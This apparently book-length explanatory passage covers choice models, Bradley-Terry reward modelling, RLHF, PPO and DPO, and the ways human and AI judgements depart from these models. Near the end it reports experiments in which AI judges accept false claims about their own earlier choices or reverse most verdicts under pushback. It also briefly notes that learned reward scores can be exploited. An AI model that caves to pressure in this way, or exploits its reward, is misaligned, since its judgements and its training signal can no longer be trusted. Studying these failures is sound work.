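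*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to split an option's utility into a basic value, an effect from each other option, an effect from each pair of other options, and so on. A decoy adds to the target's utility, and a similar option subtracts from it. A compromise effect appears when two extreme options together raise the utility of the one between them. In Frederick and colleagues' $516 gamble, the decoy raised the log odds of choosing the target over the competitor by about 0.9, ignoring the few people who chose the decoy.

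With ten options, each option's utility could have 512 such terms. DeepHalo computes them from the options' features instead of estimating each one separately. Each layer of the network adds one more order of interaction, so researchers can limit the model to pairwise interactions or include higher-order ones. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepHalo predicts choices as well as or better than leading alternatives, including models that mix all the interactions together. But even a restricted network can fit many patterns that people never show, so accuracy on sets of options outside the training data is better evidence for the model than its fit to the training data.

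## How pairwise judgements become a reward model and a trained policy

When AI developers train a system on human comparisons, they usually assume that people's choices fit on a single scale, which isn't always true. In the basic procedure, a person sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the AI system to write answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use the Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into scores.

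### From watching people to asking them

The logit rule came into AI research in the 2000s through inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what a person wants from what they do. Early versions assumed that the person acts optimally, so a single poor move could rule out their actual goal. In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir instead assumed that people choose each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × its long-run value). The next year, Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied a similar rule to whole routes, using records of taxi trips in Pittsburgh.

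AI researchers call this assumption Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist whose formula for the probabilities of a physical system's states has the same exponential form. It is the same as the logit choice rule, so the evidence against a constant λ and against IIA also counts against it.

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can demonstrate the task, and few people can steer a robot with many joints. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare attempts instead. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and usually took three to five seconds to pick the better one. The reward model scored each moment of a clip, and the difference between the two clips' total scores went into the Bradley-Terry formula. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a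 backflip.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better. The predicted probability of a choice is then 0.05 + 0.9σ(score difference), which never exceeds 95%. This combines the logit rule with the constant error rate that Harless and Camerer had used for lotteries.

Other researchers soon applied the method to text, first to write summaries and to continue passages in a given style. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI then used it to make InstructGPT, a language model that follows general instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples, then fitted a reward model to rankings for about 33,000 prompts, and finally trained the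 imitating model to score well on the reward model. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the original GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons.

### The loss from one comparison

Suppose a person prefers answer A to answer B. A reward model takes the prompt with each answer in turn and outputs a score for that answer. OpenAI made InstructGPT's reward model from a language model with 6 billion parameters by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number.

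Let Δ be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judgement had probability σ(Δ). Maximum likelihood then amounts to minimising

loss = −log σ(Δ)

The slope of the logistic function is σ(Δ)[1 − σ(Δ)], so the derivative of the loss is

d(loss)/dΔ = −σ(Δ)[1 − σ(Δ)] / σ(Δ) = −[1 − σ(Δ)]

Training lowers the loss by widening the gap Δ with a push of 1 − σ(Δ), which is the probability the reward model had given to the opposite judgement. The push is therefore stronger when the label is more surprising to the model.

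| Lead of chosen answer, Δ | Probability of the label | Loss | Push | Push with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| −4 | 2% | 4.02 | 0.98 | 0.24 |

A surprising label may mean that the reward model is badly wrong or that the person clicked the wrong button. The plain loss always treats it as a model error, although the gradient with respect to the reward gap can't exceed 1 in size. If the loss allows for some random answers, as Christiano and colleagues' does, moderately surprising labels have the most influence. A label that contradicts a very large reward gap has much less influence because it is more likely to be a slip.

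To change the scores, training has to change the network's parameters. The gradient for these is

−[1 − σ(Δ)] × [gradient of the chosen answer's score − gradient of the rejected answer's score]

The same network produces both scores, so one judgement also shifts the scores of similar answers to other prompts. In chess, each player has a separate rating, and a newcomer's first rating is a guess. A reward model, however, can score an answer that nobody has judged, which is necessary because the system will write millions of new answers.

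If everyone who judges a pair prefers A, the loss keeps falling as A's score lead grows, just as Zermelo's method gave unbeaten chess players infinite ratings. The problem is worse when only one person judges each pair, because every pair then looks unanimous. The scores stay reasonable only because the network can't easily fit each pair separately and because developers stop training early. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on each comparison only once, since further passes quickly made it worse at predicting new judgements.

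### An unknown constant for every prompt

As in any logit model, only differences in score matter. Each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so we can add a constant to all the scores for a prompt without changing the loss, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a shift.

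Suppose a poem gets a score of 3 and an answer to a tax question gets a score of 1. We can't tell from the comparisons whether the poem is a better response to its prompt than the tax answer is to its own. The difference between the two scores depends on how the network happens to generalise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to set a score above which an answer counts as acceptable. We can still use the scores to choose the best of several answers to one prompt.

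OpenAI shifted all of the InstructGPT reward model's scores by the same amount so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero. This sets the overall level but leaves the constant for each prompt undetermined.

### Ties, margins and rankings

People often judge two answers equally good. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a choice for each clip, which pushes the two scores together, and left out pairs that the person couldn't compare. OpenAI encouraged contractors to give InstructGPT outputs of similar quality the same rank, but dropped the ties when training the reward model.

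Dropping ties can exaggerate the difference between answers. Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 prefer A, 20 prefer B and 40 call it a tie. Without the ties, A wins two thirds of the judgements, which gives it a lead of 0.69 in log-odds. If a tie counts as half a win for each answer, A wins 60% and its lead is 0.41.

A third approach gives ties their own probability. In a model that the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed in 1967, a person states a preference only if one option seems better by some margin m. If Δ is now A's score minus B's,

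P(prefers A) = σ(Δ − m) and P(prefers B) = σ(−Δ − m)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. In the example, this gives A a lead of 0.49, with m = 0.90. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adds tied judgements to a newer training method, described below.

Even when there are no ties, developers can put a margin m in the loss, making it −log σ(Δ − m), so that the reward model has to separate the two answers' scores more widely. If the chosen answer leads by 1, for instance, the push to widen the gap is 0.27 without a margin and 0.50 with a margin of 1. A developer could use a larger margin when the annotator says one answer is much better, so that the scores reflect the strength of the preference. But with a margin, the formula no longer gives proper choice probabilities. If the margin is 1, two answers with equal scores would each have a 27% chance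 of winning, and the remaining 46% matches no possible outcome in data without ties.

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings by applying the logit rule repeatedly. A person picks the best answer from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. If answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the person ranks them in that order with probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

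OpenAI broke each ranking into pairs instead. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When OpenAI shuffled pairs from different prompts together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, because each answer appeared in several pairs. OpenAI therefore processed all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses.

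Rankings also hide preference cycles. Someone who judged each pair of three answers separately, following the Bradley-Terry model with scores of 2, 1 and 0, would produce a cycle about 13% of the time through noise alone. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so ranking data can't show whether the person's choices between pairs would have been consistent.

### Training the policy

A system's policy is its probability distribution over outputs. Training usually starts from a system that has learned to imitate example answers, and this starting point is called the reference policy. The reward model learned mostly from answers like those the reference policy writes, so its scores are less reliable for very different ones. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away:

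average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

The KL weight β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt, if π(y) is the policy's probability of answer y, ref(y) is the reference policy's and r(y) is the reward, the objective is

Σ π(y) {r(y) − β log[π(y)/ref(y)]}

This is the same problem as choosing with a costly default, with the reference policy as the default and β as the price of effort. The best policy, π\*, therefore has the same form:

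π\*(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose the reference policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the weights are 0.5 × exp(2) = 3.69, 0.3 × exp(1) = 0.82 and 0.2 × exp(0) = 0.20. Dividing each weight by their sum, 4.71, gives the best policy's probabilities, which are about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04.

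| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (reference policy) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 1.56 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 1.74 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.91 | 0.43 |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.69 |

At β = 1, always giving answer A would earn a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 0.69, for a net value of 1.31, which is hardly better than the 1.30 from not training. The best policy has a net value of 1.55.

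Each answer on its own also has a net value of 1.55 under the best policy. Answer A has a reward of 2 but has become more likely, so its penalty is log(0.78/0.5) = 0.45. Answer C has no reward but has become much less likely, so its penalty is −1.55. If one answer had a higher net value than another, giving the higher-valued answer more often would improve the policy.

The unknown constant for each prompt does no harm here, because it cancels when we divide by Z.

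A language model can write too many answers for anyone to compute Z, so developers approximate the best policy by trial and error, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The system writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes answers with a higher net value more likely. OpenAI applied InstructGPT's penalty at each token, or piece of text, and these penalties add up to β log[π(y)/ref(y)] for the whole answer.

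OpenAI set β to 0.02. At the exact optimum, a reward difference of 1 would multiply the reference policy's odds between two answers by exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. This is less extreme than it looks, because the probability of a long answer is a product of hundreds of token probabilities, so the reference policy's own probabilities for two answers can differ by an enormous factor. PPO also only approximates the optimum.

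### The annotators' λ and the developer's β

The best policy has the same form as a logit choice, with 1/β in place of λ, so the two parameters are easy to confuse. Researchers can only estimate λ, which describes how consistently the annotators chose, whereas the developer picks β.

The scores of a reward model trained on comparisons include λ, so r = λ × utility. The best policy is then proportional to ref(y) × exp(λu(y)/β). If the utilities are 2, 1 and 0 and the annotators' λ is 1, the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, as in the example. A second team of annotators with the same preferences but a λ of 2 would produce rewards of 4, 2 and 0. With β still at 1, the policy would give answer A 92% of the time instead of 78%. Doubling β would restore the original policy. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a fixed standard deviation, which removes this effect when λ is the same for every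 comparison.

But λ falls when options are hard to compare, as the lottery experiments showed. If annotators can't tell which of two long technical answers is better, the policy learns only a weak preference between them, even if one is much better.

If the reference policy gave every answer the same probability, then at β = 1 the best policy would choose each answer exactly as often as the annotators would, including their mistakes. A smaller β makes the policy more consistent than the annotators, if the reward model has their preferences right.

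### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Taking logarithms in the formula for the best policy and rearranging gives each reward in terms of that policy:

r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/ref(y)] + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward-model loss, and replacing π\* with the policy in training, gives

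loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/ref(rejected)])

This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each answer's score is now β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its original one. In the example, the scores of A and B at the optimum are 0.45 and −0.55. They differ by 1, as the original rewards did, so the implied chance that a person prefers A to B is still 73%.

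The gradient for the policy's parameters is

−β[1 − σ(Δ)] × [gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected)]

where Δ is the difference between the two new scores. The push again depends on how surprising the label is. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so every score is zero and every comparison has a push of one half before multiplying by β. As training goes on, comparisons that the policy already gets right lose influence. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could start producing degenerate text.

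DPO is simpler than PPO because the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models with up to 6 billion parameters, usually with β = 0.1. DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and performed at least as well on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

PPO and DPO have the same optimum in theory, but they can give different results with limited data. PPO can find good answers that nobody compared, if the reward model scores them correctly. DPO learns only from the answers in its dataset, and its loss depends only on how the chosen and rejected answers change relative to each other. Suppose we train the example policy only on the judgement that A is better than B, with β = 1. If A falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and B falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.35, even though the preferred answer has become less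 likely and C, the worst answer, has risen from 0.2 to 0.5. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list this as a known failure called likelihood displacement.

DPO has the same problem with unanimous pairs, because its loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of β. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, which Raheja and Pochhi write as (Δ − 1)². This penalises gaps above 1 as well as below it. Another variant, SimPO, keeps the logistic loss but adds a margin. It also drops the reference policy and scores an answer by its average log probability per token, so that long answers have no built-in advantage or disadvantage.

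### Current practice

Bradley-Terry reward models are still widely used, mainly for tasks where a program can't check the answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the Bradley-Terry formulation dominates current reward modelling. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* calls the Bradley-Terry loss a standard component of models that output a single score. The evidence comes mostly from research papers and reports on open models, so it is hard to say how much the leading closed systems depend on Bradley-Terry models.

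For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use automatic checks instead. A program compares the final answer with the correct one or runs the code against tests, so developers don't need a model of human choice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends such checks wherever a task allows them, because they take little compute, give the same result every time and are harder to exploit than a learned score. It reserves learned reward models for tasks such as judging whether a response is helpful. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that reward models that give a single score have done little to improve performance on hard reasoning problems.

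Generative reward models, which are language models that write a critique before giving a verdict, are the main alternative for answers that a program can't check. Developers often train them on the same human comparisons. In the usual method, as described in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise. With only two possible verdicts, a model can often be right by luck. Among the models tested in the paper, 20–30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, judged mainly by comparing it with what human annotators had written.

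This method also drops the Bradley-Terry link between scores and choice frequencies. A model rewarded only for matching the label does best by always picking the answer most people would choose, whether they would split 55–45 or 95–5.

So far, generative reward models have not been clearly more accurate than Bradley-Terry models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports results for two 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek reward models, one of each kind. Across four benchmarks, the Bradley-Terry model averaged 68.6% and the generative model 69.9%. Without one benchmark whose questions are known to have leaked into training data, the averages were 64.3% and 64.5%. The Bradley-Terry model did better on two of the remaining three benchmarks and much worse on the third.

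*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) combines these approaches to train a language model. It uses automatic checks where possible. For other tasks, it uses a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference answer. It trains this reward model on human-style preference pairs with the same logistic loss, then converts the model's output into a Bradley-Terry win rate, which serves as the reward. Comparing every response to a prompt with the same answer removes that prompt's unknown constant. The win rate also can't exceed 1, so extending a large lead adds little reward. Raising the score difference from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the win rate, but raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.10.

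*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the Bradley-Terry model to make the rewards from automatic checks more detailed. It groups a coding agent's attempts by their outcome, then compares pairs within each group and fits scores to the results. Two attempts that both pass the tests can therefore get different rewards. For eight attempts, it makes 20 of the 28 possible comparisons.

Other developers avoid comparisons by scoring each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), an AI judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive weight. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for a correct diagnosis, 3 for advice on when to see a doctor and −2 for an invented fact. A response with the right diagnosis and an invented fact, but no such advice, gets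 (5 − 2)/8 = 0.375. Whoever writes the rubric sets the weights, so the reward does not estimate how often people would prefer the response.

Even the judge may be trained without human comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its judge to match the median score that several leading AI models give on each criterion. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, reports that DeepSeek-V4 replaced single-score reward models with a generative one for tasks that are hard to check. According to the company, this reduced the need for human annotation but still required data for evaluation against rubrics.

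## How annotators' judgements depart from the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model allows annotators to disagree about which AI answer is better, but it assumes that an answer's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Real judgements violate this assumption in several ways.

### Agreement between annotators

HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, contains about 169,000 human comparisons of AI responses. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labelled it about 63% of the time. When Wu showed some of the shorter examples to 50 people from the crowdworking site Prolific, their choices matched the original labels only 56% of the time. The contractors who worked on InstructGPT agreed with each other more often, in about 73% of comparisons.

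Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. If the better answer in every pair wins with the same probability p, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 63% then means that p is 0.75, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1. Even a perfect reward model could predict only 75% of the labels. But agreement would also be 63% if everyone agreed on 26% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. In that case, the best possible model would predict only 63% of the labels.

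Wu puts the noise in HH-RLHF at 10–15%, which seems too low. Two people who made independent errors at that rate would agree 75–82% of the time. Some disagreement may not be error, because people with different values can disagree consistently. Wu cites a 2025 study by Michael Zhang and colleagues in which annotators' preferences diverged for systematic reasons on more than 30% of examples.

### Predicted and observed win rates

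A reward model is well calibrated if answers given a 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time. Checking this for a single pair takes many judgements of that pair, and *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) notes that large datasets typically have only one. Developers can instead group pairs by predicted probability, but this can hide errors. If a model gives one answer a 75% chance of winning in each of a thousand pairs, and people unanimously prefer that answer in half the pairs and split evenly on the rest, the model will appear well calibrated even though its prediction for every pair is wrong.

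MultiPref, a dataset from 227 crowdworkers, has four judgements of each comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues trained a reward model to give larger score gaps to the comparisons on which the four judgements agreed more. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, was 3 percentage points higher than that of a standard Bradley-Terry model, and it matched the standard model's final accuracy with about 30% fewer comparisons. Using the annotators' own statements that a preference was clear or slight instead gave a gain of only 0.6 points, which could be chance. The benefit from agreement shows that a single label leaves out useful information. It isn't evidence against the Bradley-Terry formula itself, since a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all four judgements would also learn larger gaps from unanimous pairs.

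Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed AI models, has many votes for some pairs of models. Xing took 15,001 votes on 74 pairs, leaving out ties, and fitted a Bradley-Terry score to each of the 32 models. The observed win rates differed only slightly from the fitted ones, though by more than chance would produce. After allowing for sampling error, Xing found a misfit of about 0.0013 bits per vote, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2 percentage points in a win rate. This is accurate enough for most uses of a leaderboard. However, each win rate averages over many prompts and voters, so the close fit is only weak evidence of how well a reward model predicts judgements of particular answers.

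### Testing for cycles

The same votes can be used to test consistency. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log odds for each pair are the difference between two scores, so they must sum to zero around any loop of compared models. Xing found that the part of the log odds that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of the total, measured in squared log odds. In data simulated from the fitted Bradley-Terry model, this share averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

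Votes can depart from the Bradley-Terry model even if voters don't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, Bradley-Terry requires A to beat C 69% of the time. If A beats C 80% of the time instead, the log odds don't add up, but the ranking is still clear. Xing concludes that no single score per AI model can explain the votes, but the test rules this out only for the logistic link function. Another link might remove some of the misfit.

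The result also depends on the treatment of ties, which made up 31% of votes in the original data. Counting each tie as half a win for both models raised the p-value from 0.008 to 0.06. Combining votes from different people and prompts can also create inconsistencies, even if every voter is consistent. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where Xing argues that answers are hardest to evaluate, and absent for mathematics, where one might also expect evaluation to be hard. Neither category had enough votes for a firm conclusion.

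Most preference data can't show whether an individual annotator's choices among AI answers are transitive. A prompt with only two answers can't produce a cycle, and neither can having the annotator rank the answers. Toyoda's proposed test for confirming weak transitivity needs the same number of comparisons for every pair, but these Arena votes cover only 74 of the 496 possible pairs. The experiments with lotteries therefore remain better evidence about individuals.

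### Reward or regret

Even a perfectly consistent annotator may judge something other than what the model assumes. In Christiano and colleagues' method, a video clip's score is the sum of the rewards collected during it. In 2022, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge a clip by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best course available from its starting point.

Suppose each move costs a delivery van 1 point and reaching its destination earns 50. In clip A, the van starts two moves from the destination, drives round the block in four moves and ends up where it began. In clip B, it starts ten moves away and drives four moves straight towards the destination. Both clips total −4 points, so a model based on summed reward predicts an even split. But clip A wasted four moves and clip B wasted none, so their regrets are 4 and 0. If people choose by regret with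 λ = 1, they pick clip B with probability σ(4), or 98%. A reward model that assumes summed reward could fit this preference only by giving extra points to something in clip B, such as the roads the van happens to use.

Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards in a simple delivery game and asked them to choose between pairs of short drives. Regret predicted their choices better than summed reward did, and reward functions fitted under the regret model led to better driving policies. The researchers also proved that enough choices based on regret would identify a reward function equivalent to the true one, while choices based on summed reward would not always do so.

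In 2025 Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the opposite approach, changing how people choose so that their choices fit the model. They showed people the summed reward or regret of each clip, trained them to follow one of the two models, or reworded the question. All three methods had significant effects. The first is hard to use outside a laboratory, because researchers can only display these numbers if they already know the reward function. Training and rewording don't have this limitation, although people may find it harder to follow a rule when the rewards are unknown.

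When annotators compare two complete answers to the same prompt, the best possible answer is the same for both, so reward and regret rank them identically. The difference between reward and regret matters more when annotators compare unfinished work, such as part of an AI agent's attempt at a long task.

### Choice blindness

Psychologists have found that people often fail to notice when an experimenter secretly swaps their choice for the option they rejected. Wu tested this with AI responses. Each of the 50 participants made 20 choices between two responses from HH-RLHF. After ten of these choices, they had to explain their decision on a page that showed only the response they had supposedly picked. Four of the ten pages showed the response they had rejected.

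In 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), the participant gave an explanation without pointing out the mistake, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. One participant, asked why Lucifer is called the morning star, chose a response about the planet Venus being associated with the Devil. The next page instead showed a response claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

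This doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because annotation platforms normally record a choice as soon as the person clicks, and the participants couldn't look back at both responses. Some of them also seem to have remembered more than the 91% suggests. AI models classified the participants' explanations, with some manual checking. In 69 of the 200 cases, the explanation fitted the response originally chosen, in 42 it fitted the swapped one, and most of the rest were too vague to classify. Nine people who had objected to none of their swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

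The experiment suggests that asking annotators to explain their choices is a poor way to catch recording errors. The experiment gives less information about how stable the choices are, because Wu didn't ask anyone to choose again between the same two responses.

### Errors that accuracy hardly shows

In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF at random and trained Bradley-Terry reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the result. The smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test data fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

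Reversing a share s of the labels changes a response's probability of winning from p to s + (1 − 2s)p. With p = 0.8 and s = 0.2, for example, the new probability is 0.68, and the score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The same response is still ahead, so a reward model can still predict the winner correctly. The smaller gap doesn't affect accuracy, which depends only on which response has the higher score.

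Smaller score gaps needn't harm training, because developers can compensate by lowering the KL weight β. But Wu found signs that the ordering of responses also got worse. For each of 200 prompts, an AI model generated 64 responses, each reward model picked the one it scored highest, and the reward model trained on unaltered labels then scored that pick. The improvement over a random pick shrank as Wu reversed more labels, and it disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Shrinking all the scores equally would not have this effect, because the same response would still score highest. Even at 50%, the reward model's own score for its pick kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. The comparison somewhat favours the model trained on unaltered labels, since its scores were also the measure of quality.

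The reward models trained on 50% reversed labels tended to rank responses by length (rank correlation 0.39), so random labels don't necessarily produce random scores. Large-scale errors can also go unnoticed in practice. Wu notes that a scoring bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset affected which response was preferred in nearly half of the examples, and that people found it only months after release, by manual inspection.

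Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. Wu links this to choice blindness, arguing that people are most easily misled about weak preferences, but Wu's evidence for that comes from AI judges. Unsure human annotators would also be more likely to pick at random than to get every difficult pair wrong.

### When annotators miss a difference

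Annotators may overlook a difference that they would care about if they noticed it. Xing's model represents this by letting the precision vary from pair to pair:

log odds of A over B = η + λ(A, B) × [considered value of A − considered value of B]

The considered value is the value the annotator would give an answer after taking in everything relevant. The precision λ(A, B) is low when the difference between A and B is hard to spot. The term η is a bias unrelated to value, such as a preference for the first answer shown. The model's form comes from rational inattention, but λ and η are taken as given.

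Suppose answers A, B and C have considered values of 2, 1 and 0, and there is no bias. B and C might have the same layout, which makes them easy to compare, while A looks different from both. The table uses numbers from Xing's example.

| Pair | Considered difference | Precision λ | Observed win rate of the first | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
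| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

A majority of annotators prefers the better answer in every pair. But a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same number of comparisons for each pair gives A a score of 0.98, B a score of 1.11 and C a score of 0, so it ranks B above A. When every pair appears equally often, the model ranks answers by their total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 120 times and B wins 128 times, because B's large majority over C outweighs its losses to A. If the data had twice as many comparisons between A and B, the model would rank A first. The learned ranking therefore depends partly on how many comparisons of each pair the developer collects.

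More labels of the same kind would not solve the problem, because if η can differ from pair to pair, any set of considered values can fit the observed choices exactly. Choices can also pass a consistency test even when the scores don't match the annotators' considered values. If annotators like a certain format, and this preference adds the same amount to an answer's log odds against every other answer, the choices will fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly, but answers in that format will get higher scores because of it.

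Low attention also makes each label less informative. Suppose we know the size of the difference between two answers but not which is better, and want at most a 5% chance of picking the wrong one. According to Xing's lower bound, we need at least 21 labels if λ times the difference is 0.4, and at least 82 if it is 0.2. An annotation team might therefore learn more from fewer, more careful judgements than from many quick ones. This model would predict the inconsistencies in the Arena votes, but pooling different voters could also produce them.

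### Response times

A choice shows which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Response times may help, because the drift-diffusion model predicts faster decisions when one option is much better. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference. The size of the difference also affected some people's choices more than others', and the highest estimated λ was six times the lowest.

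In theory, response times add the most information when people nearly always choose the same option, because the choices alone can't distinguish a large utility difference from an enormous one. Sawarni and colleagues derived formulas for a drift-diffusion model with known bounds. Under these formulas, a choice with its response time contains about as much information about the utility difference as 1.2 choices alone when 73% of people pick the better option, and about as much as seven when 98% do. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* reached a similar conclusion in simulations based on three real datasets. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including a task with images.

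Results with real timings are mixed. In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations, a method that ranked comparisons by response time matched a Bradley-Terry model with only 61–83% as much data, but it performed poorly on the response times recorded for MultiPref's annotators. Those annotators also rated each answer on several criteria and wrote justifications, so the recorded times included much more than the choice itself. Long answers also take longer to read, although Kaufmann and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing times only among examples of similar length.

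*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate the average preference of a group whose members differ. If 60 people slightly prefer B and 40 strongly prefer A, B wins the vote, but the quick decisions of A's supporters could show that the average preference favours A. The method doesn't require knowing who made which choice, but it assumes that everyone is equally cautious.

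Echenique and colleagues tested it on real choices and response times from 98 people, who chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They wanted to recover the average weights that people put on money and delay. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the direction of a Bradley-Terry model's estimate was off by about 6.5 degrees, and using response times reduced the error to about 3.6 degrees. The task was much simpler than comparing two pages of text, though. Of all these results, only the MultiPref one used real timings from people comparing AI outputs.

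Response times also probably can't reveal differences that annotators miss. In the drift-diffusion model, a large difference that is hard to see and a small difference that is easy to see would both produce evidence slowly, leading to a slow, uncertain choice. Response times are more useful for spotting haste, since a person who decides quickly but inconsistently probably didn't look carefully.

### AI judges

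AI judges can compare far more answers than people can, but they are not always consistent either. Wu asked 15 AI models to choose between the responses in 200 HH-RLHF pairs, then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other response. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some models seem to have relied on rereading their own explanations to reject the false claim. When Wu had the models choose without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

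Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly described a model's choice but said that the other response was much better, the median model reversed its choice 91% of the time. The models included GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are well behind the best current ones. In training, a judge normally gives its verdicts without anyone arguing with it, so whether they are consistent with each other matters more than whether it changes them when challenged.

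Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven open-weight models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. They judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions. Every model violated strong transitivity significantly more than chance on every task, even with the order and wording held fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

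None of the tasks involved judging AI outputs, so the results don't show how often such violations occur in reward modelling. The test also used enough repeated comparisons to detect very small departures. After subtracting the shortfall expected by chance, the average shortfall from strong transitivity was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

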